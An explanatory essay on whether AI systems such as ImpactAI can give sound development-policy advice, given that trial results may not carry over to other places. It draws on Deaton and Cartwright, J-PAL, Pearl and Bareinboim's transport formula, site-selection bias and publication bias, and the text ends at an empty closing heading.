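# Whether AI-recommended development policy can survive the external validity problem

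## What external validity means and how AI enters development policy

External validity is the extent to which a study's result also holds for people, places, times or implementers other than the ones studied. The question comes up constantly in development policy because governments and donors often adopt programmes based on evidence from elsewhere. A ministry that learns of a successful school programme in Kenya wants to know what the same programme would do in its own districts, but the Kenyan researchers measured its effect in Kenya. Human advisers have always faced this problem, and AI systems now face it too, including some that can search thousands of studies and answer in seconds.

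### How a trial measures an effect

Much of the evidence comes from randomized controlled trials (RCTs), which assign a programme by chance so that the difference in outcomes between groups estimates the programme's effect. Suppose a district has 100 primary schools, and its education ministry wants to know whether free lunches raise attendance. Researchers draw lots to choose 50 schools that will serve lunch for a year, while the other 50 carry on as before. At the end of the year, attendance averages 78 percent in the lunch schools and 70 percent in the rest. The gap of 8 percentage points estimates the average treatment effect, which is the mean change in an outcome that a programme causes in a given population.

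Each school has two possible attendance rates, Y(1) if it serves lunch and Y(0) if it does not. The effect on that school is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average treatment effect is the mean of these differences, E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. Nobody can observe both rates for one school in the same year. Drawing lots still lets the ministry estimate the average effect, because a school's wealth, remoteness or management has no influence on which group it joins. Apart from the lunches, the two groups differ only by chance, and these chance differences tend to shrink as the number of schools grows. If the ministry had let schools choose whether to serve lunch, the better-run schools might have volunteered, and the comparison would have mixed the effect of lunch with the effect of good management.

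A study has internal validity when it correctly measures the effect in the place and group studied. Randomization secures this if the trial goes roughly to plan, but it does not improve external validity. Drawing lots to decide which of the 100 schools served lunch did not affect how those schools compare with schools elsewhere.

Suppose lunch raises attendance by 12 points among children who come to school hungry and does nothing for the others. If two-thirds of the children in the trial district come hungry, the average effect is 2/3 × 12, or 8 points. In a second district, where only one child in six comes hungry, it is 2 points. A minister who expected 8 points there would be wrong, even though the trial was sound and lunch has the same effect on a hungry child in both districts. A ministry that knew about the role of hunger could recalculate the effect for its own schools, but it would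 not learn that hunger mattered from the published average alone.

### Four ways a result can fail to carry over

The programme failed in the second district because the people there were different. This can happen even near the original trial site, for instance when a trial enrols only schools near a paved road and the ministry then extends the programme to schools in the hills.

A school lunch programme that worked in one place can fail in another, even when the people are much the same. The children may be just as hungry, but the schools may have no clean water to cook with, or the harvest may keep pupils at home whatever the school serves. A result can also stop holding within a single district as conditions change. If the government starts paying cash grants to poor families a few years after the trial, fewer children arrive hungry and the lunches help less.

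Results can also depend on who implements a programme, even when its design on paper is identical. A charity that runs a trial in fifty schools may hire its own cooks and inspect every kitchen weekly, while a ministry running the programme in five thousand schools has to rely on teachers who already have a full day's work and on suppliers whom it pays late.

A government that copies a programme from abroad usually changes all four at once. If the result disappoints, it may be very hard to tell which change was responsible.

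### What an AI system may do for a ministry

A ministry in this position might give an AI system four different jobs. The system can summarize evidence by finding the trials of school lunches and setting out their results. It can forecast an effect, estimating how much lunches would change attendance in the ministry's own districts. It can recommend one policy over another, such as lunches over free uniforms. Or it can select the schools or households that will receive a programme the ministry has already adopted. Van de Laar's *AI is changing the policy cycle. Are policymakers ready?* divides the field similarly, by stage of policymaking: synthesis of documents while a government is defining a problem, forecasting and simulation while it compares options, targeting once a policy is under way, and evaluation afterwards.

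An AI recommendation is advice on which policy to adopt, produced wholly or largely by an AI system, whoever makes the decision. A system that chooses among policies is making a recommendation. A single forecast is not a recommendation, but forecasts for every option nearly amount to one, since the official then only has to pick the best. A summary of what happened elsewhere is not a recommendation either, though the distinction is less clear when the summary ranks rival programmes by their average effects. Van de Laar argues that modelling the outcomes of different options can take some of the politics out of the choice, but insists that AI cannot decide what is fair. The second point limits the first, because a forecast of attendance does not settle whether attendance matters more than, say, child health.

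Selecting recipients lies outside the definition, because the ministry has already settled on the policy. It still merits discussion because AI has done it in several poor countries, with uneven results. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) covers the best-known case. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo needed to send out emergency cash quickly and without face-to-face contact. Researchers working with the government combined mobile phone records with satellite images to estimate who was poorest, and the programme paid those people by phone. It missed fewer poor people than targeting by area alone would have. The same approach had mixed results in Afghanistan.

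Phone-based targeting did badly in Bangladesh. Researchers there measured consumption in 5,000 households, trained a model on more than 1,500 features of their phone use, and applied it to a cash programme meant for the poorest 21 percent of the population. The model reached an estimated 32 percent of the poor, compared with 52 percent for a conventional survey of household assets and 21 percent for handing out the money at random. The researchers trained this model on Bangladeshi data, so the broader finding that phone records are a good guide to poverty failed to carry over from Togo. The contrast between the two countries is probably a little smaller than it looks, because phone targeting was compared with crude targeting by area in Togo and with a much more expensive visit to every household in Bangladesh.

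AI tools can also carry over assumptions from other places through their training data. The World Bank report describes a clinical tool in Nigeria that tended to recommend more laboratory tests than were appropriate, in line with practice in high-income countries.

### How governments use AI now

Most documented uses of AI in government do not involve choosing policy. For its 2026 report, the World Bank surveyed governments in 60 economies at all income levels. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?* reports that most of them use AI in some form, but 44 percent of governments' internal use is by individual public servants for ad hoc tasks such as searching for information or summarizing a document. More organized uses include detecting under-declared income in the Philippines, detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays in Thailand, and helping to correct state examinations in the Democratic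 Republic of Congo. None of these systems recommends which programme a government should adopt. Poor or missing data was among the most common obstacles at every income level, which matters here because a forecast for a particular district requires data about that district.

Procurement records show a similar pattern. The World Bank team used a language model to sort about 6.1 million public contracts. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, governments used back-office AI mainly for decision support, analysis of geographic data and early warning, and it was overwhelmingly predictive rather than generative. The team's examples of back-office AI involve narrower tasks than advising on policy. In Kenya, for instance, an algorithm matches more than 10,000 court cases a year with mediators, and court officers make the final assignments.

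Richer governments have gone somewhat further. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 13 of the 36 member countries with data use AI to support policymaking, while 31 use it for internal processes. The data come from 2023 and 2024, so use is very likely higher now. Even the OECD's example of AI in policymaking, the United Kingdom's Parlex, is a retrieval tool that finds and analyses what members of parliament have said on a subject. Thirteen countries also use generative AI to help write policy documents, and it is hard to say how often it also helps them decide the policy.

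The simplest case of AI-recommended policy is an official asking a general-purpose chatbot which programme to adopt and following the answer. Contracts and official surveys are likely to miss this informal use, and it often leaves no record, which makes it hard to oversee.

### Tools built on development evidence

A few specialized tools come closer to policy advice. The most developed is ImpactAI, from the World Bank's Development Economics unit, which answers questions about development programmes from a database of RCTs. The World Bank team explains that language models build the database by reading the full text of each trial, identifying which group received which intervention, and extracting the measured effects. The software then divides each effect by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), so that users can compare a gain in crop yields with a gain in school enrolment. (The exact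 measure, Hedges' g, includes a correction for small samples.) The mean effect in the database is 0.07 SD.

In one of the team's illustrations, a $500 transfer with six weeks of farm training in western Kenya raises crop production by 0.31 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.49. The interval covers uncertainty about the effect in western Kenya but not the further uncertainty about what the same package would do in Malawi, which could be much larger.

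When a user asks a question, the system described in *ImpactAI* (Wang, 2026) identifies the programme, outcome and region it concerns and retrieves the matching studies. The system averages their results with a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ from study to study. A language model then writes an answer from those studies alone, with a citation for each claim. A team that asks about cash transfers and women's empowerment in South Asia receives a summary arranged by type of transfer. The summary flags gaps in the evidence and links to each study's country, design and population. The team still has to judge whether those studies fit its own setting. Wang describes the tool as "not a replacement for expert judgment" and lists better support for questions of external validity among the next steps.

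ImpactAI summarizes and compares but does not forecast. The World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, written before the launch, states that the first version makes no predictions, though the developers were working on models that would. The same page suggests that comparing approaches will help users allocate resources more effectively. Using the comparisons this way can turn a summary into a recommendation, because a user who picks the programme with the largest average is treating a mean over other places as a forecast for their own.

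EvalExplorer does a similar job for the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office (FCDO), drawing on the thousands of evaluation reports that the department has commissioned. Staff use it to compare programmes and gather lessons without reading each report. During the 2026 Ebola outbreak, the department's evaluation unit used it to identify which past FCDO investments against the disease had been most successful, and the findings fed into advice for ministers. The work took three days according to the Frontier Tech Hub's *Introducing OASIS*, or two according to its *Are we about to waste it?*, where it would once have taken weeks. The Hub, which hosts the tool, gives no comparable figure for accuracy. Officials asked EvalExplorer what had worked in earlier outbreaks, and the people writing the advice had to judge whether it would work in the present one.

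Other tools are at an earlier stage. 3ie's *DevChat*, still in development, helps users find studies in a large collection of impact evaluations. Policy Atlas, a prototype from the British foundation Nesta, is meant to help policymakers pinpoint the ideas that could have the greatest impact, which is close to choosing among policies (*Using AI to generate policy blueprints*). In a pilot for the FCDO, K4DD found the AI research tools of early 2026 useful for generating initial ideas but of limited help with complex questions (*AI and Rapid Evidence Reviews*, 2026). Whether a programme would work in a particular district is a complex question, although newer models may well do better at it.

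### Three positions

There are three main views on whether AI systems should go further and advise poor regions on what to adopt. The optimistic view is that AI can pool enough evidence from enough different settings to advise well across countries. Critics of randomized trials reply that results, however many we collect, can't be applied elsewhere unless we know why they arose. A third view, drawing on the history of centrally planned schemes, is that plans made at a distance fail because planners lack knowledge that only local people have.

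## The case that AI can advise well across countries

### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which develops and sells AI models, offers the most ambitious version of the optimistic view. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines the world five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", meaning systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work on their own for weeks and run as millions of copies. The section on poor countries starts from the gap in output per person between sub-Saharan Africa, at about $2,000 a year, and the United States, at about $75,000.

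Amodei thinks economic policy would benefit a good deal from greater intelligence. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10 percent a year in the late twentieth century, which he credits to human planners who got a few large decisions right, such as promoting exports and not relying on natural resources. He finds it plausible that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could match or exceed that record. In his "dream scenario" the developing world grows by 20 percent a year, half of it from AI-enabled economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He estimates that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present output per person in five to ten years. Growth of 20 percent a year multiplies an economy by about 2.5 in five years and by about 6 in ten, so ten years is the more realistic figure.

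Amodei calls himself an "informed amateur" in development economics and is less confident about growth than about new technology. He suspects that an economy resembles a chaotic system, in which small errors compound so fast that even a huge increase in computing power extends forecasts only slightly. He is therefore sceptical that AI could solve the "socialist calculation problem", the difficulty of centrally planning production and prices without the information that markets gather from millions of people. He thinks governments will not, and should not, hand their economic policy to an AI. Corruption and weak institutions could defeat a good plan, and some governments may not want the advice, which he accepts as their right. Better models would not directly remove these obstacles, which lie in economies and governments, but Amodei expects that intelligence will eventually make it possible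 to get around many such limits.

Amodei has a commercial interest in governments wanting this kind of advice. A more serious weakness is that his evidence on growth consists of a few countries that succeeded. He does not discuss countries whose planners tried similar policies and failed, and applying lessons from East Asia to sub-Saharan Africa raises the external validity problem again for whole economies. His case is stronger on health, where he is also most optimistic. Centrally directed campaigns eradicated smallpox, and vaccines depend on biology that people everywhere largely share.

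In a more modest version of the optimistic view, AI advises on choices between specific programmes, such as school lunches and free uniforms. The government, not an AI finance minister, makes the decision.

### How a system builds a recommendation from past studies

Suppose a ministry wants to raise attendance in a district where one child in six comes to school hungry, and has money for either lunches or uniforms. An AI system would first search for trials of both. It should include unpublished trials, since journals may favour striking results, which would make a programme look better than it is.

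The system then has to extract each trial's results and the conditions that produced them. In the World Bank team's example, a Kenyan paper on cash transfers and farm training, ImpactAI's software keeps only the three of its 12 tables that report main effects. It takes 24 estimates from these tables, one for each of three treatment groups on each of eight outcomes, with a margin of error for each. It also records who delivered the programme, to whom, how often and for how long.

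A separate language model rereads the paper and flags entries that do not match it. When the team compared the software's output with that of seven trained annotators, its precision was close to theirs. The software performs worse on trials that combine many treatments. If it attaches an effect to the wrong treatment group, every later calculation that uses that effect will be wrong.

Next, the system needs a description of the place where the ministry would carry out the policy. One method for deciding what to describe comes from *A practical framework for evidence-informed policy* by J-PAL, a research network based at MIT that runs RCTs of anti-poverty programmes. The method divides the question "will this program work here?" into smaller questions that follow from the theory behind the programme. For school lunches, the ministry would need to know whether hunger keeps children at home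 in this district, whether a meal brings hungry children to school, and whether its schools can serve one every day. Trials from other countries can help with the second question, but the first and third require local facts.

Rachel Glennerster and Mary Ann Bates, who devised the framework, also describe it in *The Generalizability Puzzle*, an article in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*. It opens with a request from Rwanda's government about a programme, tested in Kenya, that taught schoolgirls about risky behaviour.

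The system can now forecast an effect. The simplest method treats the new district as one more draw from the same pool as the trial sites. Let yᵢ be the effect that researchers measured in trial i. Then

yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

where μ is the average effect across places, uᵢ is the amount by which the true effect in place i differs from that average, and eᵢ is the chance error in the trial. The variance of uᵢ is the between-site variation, τ². A forecast for a new place must allow for this variation as well as for uncertainty about the average, so its 95 percent interval is roughly

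μ ± 1.96 × √(τ² + SE²)

where μ is now the estimated average and SE is its standard error.

Suppose the lunch trials show an average gain of 5 percentage points in attendance, with a standard error of 1 point, and τ is 3 points. The interval for the average effect runs from about 3 to 7 points. The interval for the effect in a single new district runs from about −1 to 11, so the ministry could not rule out that lunches would have no effect there.

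Information about the district can improve this forecast. If the trials show that lunches help more where more children are hungry, the system can use the district's own hunger rate, which here lowers the forecast from 5 points to 2. If hunger also explains enough of the variation between places to cut the unexplained part of τ from 3 points to 1.5, and the standard error stays at 1 point, the interval narrows to about −1.5 to 5.5. A language model can also skip these equations and forecast directly from a written description of the programme and the place.

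The last step is to compare costs. Suppose lunches cost $40 per child per year, while uniforms cost $8 and raise attendance by 1 point. In a 200-day school year, the 2-point gain from lunches adds four days of school per child at $10 each, and uniforms add two days at $4 each, so the system recommends uniforms. If it had used the 8-point effect from the original trial district, it would have estimated $2.50 per extra day for lunches and recommended lunches instead. The World Bank team does not list cost among the details it records for each estimate, so a ministry using ImpactAI would have to find its own cost figures.

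### Whether there is enough evidence

The case for following an AI system's policy recommendation rests on four claims. First, there is more evidence than any official could read. Second, an official without a local trial would otherwise have to guess, so the system only has to do better than that guess. Third, a description of a programme and its setting partly predicts the programme's effect. Fourth, the system's forecast can include a measure of its uncertainty.

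Few people dispute that there is too much research to read. 3ie's Development Evidence Portal holds more than 20,000 impact evaluations and over 1,700 systematic reviews. At an hour each, the evaluations alone would take a full-time reader about ten years. The World Bank says ImpactAI draws on more than 15,000 randomized trials.

There may not be enough evidence on any particular decision. An example search on ImpactAI's home page shows 31 relevant trials across six kinds of programme, with eight trials of cash transfers and only three of water and sanitation. Three trials are too few to show much about how an effect varies with local conditions. The World Bank also said before the launch that the tool handled only studies in English, which would exclude evaluations a West African government had published in French.

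### The comparison with human judgement

Officials rarely have a rigorous evaluation of a programme from the place where they would run it, so they usually have to guess its effects. Vivalt (2026) argues in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* that AI forecasts then only need to be better than human ones. By this standard, an AI forecast with a large error is still useful if the official's error would have been larger.

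The Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers describe a study and invite people to predict its results, provides a good deal of evidence on human forecasts. Studies posted in 2024 covered cash transfers and psychosocial training for refugees in Kenya, support for mothers' mental health in Nigeria, and changes to the design of an online shop, among other topics. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024. By the platform's count, these had drawn 53,298 forecasts from more than 4,700 people. Results were available for 66 of the projects.

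On average, the forecasters overestimated the effects. Academics were slightly more accurate than other forecasters, but expertise in a study's field did not make forecasts more accurate. More confident forecasters were less accurate, which is a problem for ministers, who may well listen to the adviser who sounds most certain.

Experts also struggle to choose between policies. In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academic experts about seven large experiments in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. Only 65 percent of the experts could identify which of two policies had the larger effect, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Policymakers may do worse. In *Forecasting Research Results*, Vivalt reports that their expectations of programmes were higher and more varied than those of researchers.

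This suggests that an official's unaided guess is easy to beat, but a ministry can also improve on it without AI. DellaVigna and Vivalt show that human forecasts get better if one gives more weight to people with a good record and shrinks the predictions to correct for optimism. For example, a forecast of 0.20 SD might move halfway towards the average of 0.07 SD in ImpactAI's database, giving 0.135 SD. Averaging the forecasts of even a small group also helps, and surveys on the platform typically attract about 50 responses. For a large decision, it is therefore fairer to compare an AI system with a panel of this kind. The official's own guess is a reasonable standard for the many smaller decisions on which nobody would convene a panel.

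DellaVigna and Vivalt's finding about expertise gives a ministry reason to doubt that an education economist will forecast better than other academics. It does not settle how well a district officer would forecast, because knowing the local schools is different from knowing an academic field.

### Which differences between places matter

The average human forecast on the platform nevertheless predicted the actual effect fairly well. The forecasters read descriptions of studies whose results were not yet available, so the descriptions, together with what people already knew, must have carried useful information. Vivalt's tests of language models support the same conclusion. This is the most contested of the four claims, because a description may leave out the condition that made a programme work.

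Any two places differ in countless ways, and a system that treated every difference as a reason for doubt could never recommend anything. In the podcast interview *How AI can put 20 years of development evidence to work* (Phillips and Dhaliwal, 2026), Iqbal Dhaliwal, J-PAL's global executive director and a former Indian civil servant, separates rules that a government can change from real differences of context. Suppose officials reject a programme that worked in India because it needs six hours and fifteen minutes a day and teachers in Ghana work only six hours. Dhaliwal regards that as a problem with a rule, which the government can solve. He thinks a real difference, such as having 60 pupils per teacher instead of 20, is worth worrying about.

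An AI system could apply this distinction when it compares the trial sites with the target setting. It might advise the ministry to adopt the Indian programme and lengthen the school day by fifteen minutes, but it would lower its forecast of the programme's effect if classes were three times as large as in the trials. This strengthens the optimistic case, because the AI can recommend ways to remove some of the obstacles to carrying a result over.

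The distinction is not always clear, though. Teachers may refuse to work longer without more pay, which could make the fifteen minutes very hard to obtain, while a government with enough money could reduce class sizes by hiring teachers. It is often more useful to ask how much a change would cost and who could block it, but a written description of the school system may not include this information.

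Dhaliwal is wary of plans that skip such details. He cites One Laptop per Child, a scheme to give schoolchildren cheap computers, which failed because schools lacked technical support, suitable lesson plans and in some cases electricity. He thinks most people's hypotheses about how a programme will work are optimistic and leave out the steps between the purchase and the result. J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) applies the same lesson to programmes that use AI, and lists weak state capacity and low trust among the obstacles. An AI recommendation that gave only a forecast and a price would also leave out those steps, so a careful system would set out what has to go right at each one.

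### Stating uncertainty

If an adviser gives an 80 percent interval with every forecast, a ministry can check the adviser's record by seeing whether about eight in ten results fall inside. Vivalt found that results fell inside the AI forecasts' intervals at close to the stated rate. This compares well with the human forecasters, who tended to be more wrong when they were more confident.

Intervals also help a ministry decide whether to test a policy before expanding it. If school lunches might change attendance by anywhere from −1.5 to 5.5 points, the ministry could try them in 20 schools before paying for 5,000. If even the low end of the interval justified the cost, it could reasonably go ahead.

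Few people object to stating uncertainty, but they disagree about how far a good record in past studies justifies trusting the next forecast. Researchers can run trials only where they find a willing partner, safe roads and schools that open most days. A ministry may most need advice about districts that lack all three, where forecast intervals that were reliable in places suited to trials could be much too narrow.

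## The case from critics of randomized trials

Critics of randomized trials accept that a well-run trial correctly measures an effect in the place where it happens, but they object to what governments infer from it. The fullest statement of the objection is *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), by Angus Deaton, an economist at Princeton, and Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science at Durham. They think trials can be very useful, but only when combined with other kinds of research that explain why a programme worked, because without that explanation a trial result is evidence only about the people in the trial.

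### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, separates three claims that people often run together: that a policy works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. A trial can establish the first, but a minister needs the third. *Evidence-Based Policy*, which Cartwright wrote with Jeremy Hardie the same year, sets out two extra premises that would connect the first claim to the third, and the trial provides no evidence for either. One is that the policy can play the same causal role in the new place, meaning that the chain of causes that led from the policy to the outcome in the trial also exists there. The other is that the new place has the support factors, which are the conditions a programme needs to have its effect.

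Conditional cash transfers pay poor parents who send their children to school and take them to clinics. They spread to about thirty countries after a successful trial of Mexico's Progresa programme. Deaton and Cartwright say that for such a programme to work, parents must want the money and must not strongly object to schooling or vaccination. Schools and clinics must be close enough and have enough staff, and the agency in charge must care about the families. Many countries meet these conditions, so it is not surprising that the transfers have worked in many of them. But Santiago Levy, the founder of Progresa, has warned that some governments want to copy it in places that have no clinics.

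Deaton and Cartwright put the point in an equation. Simplified a little, the outcome for person i is

Yᵢ = θ(wᵢ)Tᵢ + other causes

where Tᵢ is 1 if the person receives the programme and 0 if not, wᵢ lists the support factors present for that person, and θ turns the list into the size of the effect. The average treatment effect is the mean of θ(wᵢ) across the people in the trial. Two places have the same average effect only if this mean is the same in both, and support factors are exactly the kind of thing that differs from place to place. Even for conditional cash transfers, Deaton and Cartwright cite 29 estimates of the effect on school attendance that run from −8 to +38 percentage points. All but four are positive. A ministry could reasonably conclude that the transfers usually raise attendance, but it could not tell whether they would be better value than school lunches.

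The external validity problem affects any adviser that ranks programmes by their past results. J-PAL published a comparison of how many extra years of schooling different programmes bought for $100. Deworming in Kenya came top with 11.91 years, while cash transfers in Mexico bought 0.01. The deworming trial took place in Busia, a district beside Lake Victoria with some of the highest rates of worm infection in Kenya. Where few children have worms, the pills can do little for attendance. An AI system that recommended deworming because it topped the table would be assuming that the target setting had the same infection rate as Busia.

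Finding trials from similar places, the usual advice, does not settle whether a result will hold elsewhere. Two districts may match on income, literacy and distance from the capital and still differ in the one condition that matters. The US Department of Education tells schools to seek evidence from settings like their own, but Deaton and Cartwright note that it does not define "similar". More trials with the same result do not settle the question either. Deaton and Cartwright borrow Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken that learns from long experience that the farmer brings food every morning, until he wrings its neck on Christmas morning. The chicken could not predict this because it did not know why the farmer was feeding it.

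### Nutrition in Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh

Cartwright's main example is a nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu, in southern India. It covered the rural districts with the worst nutrition, where about 9 million people lived. Staff monitored children's health, gave extra food and taught mothers how to feed their children better on small budgets. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited between half and three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes in the area.

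In 1995 the Bank began to support a similar project in Bangladesh. Rol and Cartwright (2012), in *Warranting the use of causal claims*, quote the Bank's later admission that it had copied the Tamil Nadu design "with little effort to adapt the project to local circumstances". Heaver (2002), in *India's Tamil Nadu Nutrition Program*, lists intensive analysis before the design stage among the reasons for the original project's success. Bangladesh thus received a design based on that analysis, without an equivalent study of its own. After six years, Save the Children found as much malnutrition in the project areas as outside them.

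Cartwright explains the failure by asking what general principle the planners relied on. They probably assumed that children's nutrition improves when mothers know more about feeding and the project supplies extra food. That held in Tamil Nadu, but in Bangladesh families often gave the child the project's food in place of the child's usual share, which went to somebody else. Many mothers also had little control over what the family ate. Men did the shopping, and where a wife lived with her mother-in-law, the mother-in-law ran the women's side of the household.

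One principle that might hold in both Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh is that a child's nutrition improves when a project teaches the person who obtains and shares out the food, provided that this person puts the child's interests first and the child actually eats more. Teaching mothers seems to have fit this principle in Tamil Nadu but often did not in Bangladesh. Rol and Cartwright add that the nanny would probably be the right person to teach in Mayfair, a rich part of London.

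An AI system could summarize a study accurately and still give bad advice. If it recorded the Tamil Nadu programme as "nutrition education for mothers", it would be correct but would lead a ministry in Bangladesh to teach the wrong people. The system would have to work out that the mothers mattered because they controlled the food, and the original report may never have mentioned this if everyone involved took it for granted.

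The evidence from Bangladesh is more mixed than the philosophers' account suggests. *Maintaining Momentum to 2015?* (2005), a World Bank evaluation of the project, reports that about two-thirds of women decided alone what to cook, as did 42 percent of those who lived with their mother-in-law. The project also had faults that would have hurt it almost anywhere. More than two-thirds of the children who qualified for extra food did not get it. Those who did gained weight, particularly if they were over a year old. The evaluators estimated that the project cut malnutrition by at most 5 percent, against targets of 25 percent for moderate cases and 40 percent for severe ones. Poor management and differences between the two places both contributed to this shortfall, but it is hard to say how much each mattered.

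The example also shows little about randomized trials in particular, because the Tamil Nadu evidence did not come from one. The mistake was in applying that evidence to another place, and Deaton and Cartwright accept that this is just as risky with other kinds of study. They object that people take extra care over the trial and then little care over applying its results elsewhere.

Howard White, who led the Bangladesh evaluation, learned about the influence of mothers-in-law by reading anthropology. An AI system could have drawn on the same literature, but one limited to randomized trials, as ImpactAI is, would have missed it.

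### Weaker evidence from the right place

If applying a foreign trial requires so many added premises, a ministry might do better with a flawed study of its own population. Pritchett and Sandefur (2015), in *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters*, tested this idea by comparing non-randomized evidence from the place in question with trial evidence from elsewhere, for several common policies including microcredit, migration and education programmes. They judged each by its mean squared error, the average squared gap between the estimate and the true effect. The local evidence had the lower error. Its advantage shrank as the number of trials elsewhere grew, but did not necessarily disappear.

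Suppose, for example, that the true effect of school lunches varies between districts with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and a trial in one district has a standard error of 1 point. If the ministry uses the trial result to forecast the effect in a second district, the forecast can be wrong because of chance, because the first district is unusual, or because the second one is. Its mean squared error is 1² + 3² + 3², or 19. Now suppose some schools in the second district already offer lunch, and the ministry compares them with the rest. This estimate has a standard error of 2 points. It also has a bias of b points, because better-run schools were more likely to offer lunch. Its mean squared error is 4 + b², so it is more accurate than the trial forecast as long as the bias is less than about 3.9 points.

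If the ministry could average very many foreign trials, the first two sources of error would nearly vanish, leaving an error of 9. The local study would then have the smaller error only if its bias were below about 2.2 points. More foreign trials improve the forecast, but they cannot measure how the ministry's district differs from the average.

This argument has two important limits. A ministry rarely knows how biased its own study is, so it cannot be sure whether the argument applies to its case. And a local comparison is possible only if the programme already exists locally. A government considering its first school lunches has no schools that serve them to compare with schools that don't.

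Bates and Glennerster object in their *Stanford Social Innovation Review* article that relying mainly on local evidence would waste what other countries have learned, but the ministry can use both local and foreign evidence. If the local study's bias is typically about 3 points and could run in either direction, its mean squared error is 13. Averaging it with the foreign trial, with about 60 percent of the weight on the local study, gives a mean squared error of 7.7, well below that of either alone. An AI system could easily do this calculation, but someone would first have to give it the local study and a realistic estimate of that study's bias.

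### The transport formula

Sometimes researchers know which local condition changes a programme's effect and can adjust for it. Pearl and Bareinboim, in *External Validity* (2015), work out when such an adjustment is valid. To transport a result is to infer an effect in the target setting from results obtained elsewhere, under stated assumptions. In the simplest case the formula is

P*(y|do(x)) = Σz P(y|do(x),z)P*(z)

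Here y is an outcome, such as a child being fully vaccinated, and x is a policy, such as paying parents who bring their children for vaccination. do(x) means that somebody puts the policy in place, as in a trial, rather than observing who already has it. z is a condition that changes the policy's effect and is more common in one place than the other, such as living near a clinic. The vertical bar means "given". P refers to probabilities in the trial population and P* to probabilities in the target setting. Σz means adding up the results for every value of z, in this case near and far.

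The first term on the right comes from the trial, and the second from a survey of the target setting. The left-hand side is the chance that a child in the target setting would be vaccinated under the policy. To find the policy's effect, the ministry calculates this chance with and without the payments and takes the difference.

Suppose the payments raise vaccination by 20 percentage points among families near a clinic and by 2 points among families far from one. In the trial region, 80 percent of families live near a clinic, so the average effect is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 2, or 16.4 points. In the target district only 20 percent do, and the effect there is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 2, or 5.6 points. A ministry that relied on the published average would expect almost three times the true effect.

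The breakdown can also improve the policy. Cartwright argues that a government should look for the mix of conditions that lets the policy do the most good, rather than reproduce the trial's mix, which was an accident of where the trial took place. The ministry here might offer payments only near clinics, or spend part of the budget on mobile clinics for people who live farther away.

The formula is valid only if z includes every condition that changes the effect and differs between the two places. In a third district, 80 percent of families might live near a clinic, as in the trial region, but the nurses might have gone unpaid for months and the clinics might be empty. The formula gives 16.4 points again. If living beside an empty clinic is no better than living far from a working one, the true effect is 2 points. The calculation contains no mistake, and the ministry could not detect the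 problem from the trial data or the survey of distances.

Dividing trial data more finely cannot reveal the influence of a condition that did not vary where the trial took place. If every clinic in the trial region had a nurse, the trial contains no comparison between clinics with and without one. Pritchett and Sandefur (2013), in *Context Matters for Size*, show that in several important cases in economics, effects vary because of conditions shared across a whole economy or institution rather than individuals' characteristics.

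AI systems can pool trials from many regions, some with nurses and some without, which is a good answer to this objection where the trials are numerous and record the right conditions. If the papers record only the distance to the clinic, a system cannot learn from them that nurses matter. The IGC, an economic research centre in London, makes the related point that once researchers have repeated an experiment often enough, they can test directly whether results from some sites predict results at others.

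Deaton and Cartwright have a more general worry about methods of this kind. Randomization is attractive because it lets researchers measure an effect without first knowing what else influences the outcome, but they need that knowledge to transport the result to another setting. A credible trial doesn't make their assumptions about causes more credible.

### What an AI system inherits from published trials

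Both the optimist's answer and the random-effects forecast, which treats a new district as one more draw from the pool of trial sites, assume that the pool is reasonably representative. There are good reasons to doubt this. Trials are possible only where practical conditions allow, and Deaton and Cartwright worry that these conditions influence the choice of site too much. A place that meets them is likely to be better run than average, and good management is a support factor for most programmes.

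The clearest evidence that this matters comes from Hunt Allcott's *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015), which covers 111 randomized trials in the United States, with 8.6 million households, of a scheme that sent people reports on their energy use. Even with detailed data on individual households from the first 10 sites, Allcott's predictions of the effect at the next 101 were substantially too high. One reason was that electricity companies in environmentally minded areas had adopted the scheme first, and their customers responded more strongly to it.

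The bias Allcott found was in trials of American energy reports, so its size is a poor guide for a development ministry planning school lunches in a poor district. Its cause is probably more general. Charities and governments tend to try a programme first where they expect it to succeed, so an AI system that learns from these trials will overestimate the programme's effect at later sites. Giving the system more data about each site helps only if the data include whatever made the early sites promising.

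Selective publication adds a second bias in the same direction. Suppose a programme raises attendance by 2 points everywhere, many teams run trials of it with a standard error of 2 points, and journals accept only statistically significant results. An estimate would then have to reach about 3.9 points to be published. Roughly one trial in six would reach that threshold, and the published estimates would average about 5 points, two and a half times the true effect. Real journals are less strict, and researchers can post unpublished results online, so the actual distortion is probably smaller. But an AI system that averaged the published trials would reproduce any distortion in them, and adding more published trials would make its estimate look more precise without removing the bias.

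Human advisers read the same journals and inherit the same biases. An AI system can do more to correct them, for instance by searching registers for unpublished trials, or by lowering its forecasts when all the evidence comes from small studies. Site selection is harder to correct, because there are no results from places where nobody ran a trial.

### The trialists' reply

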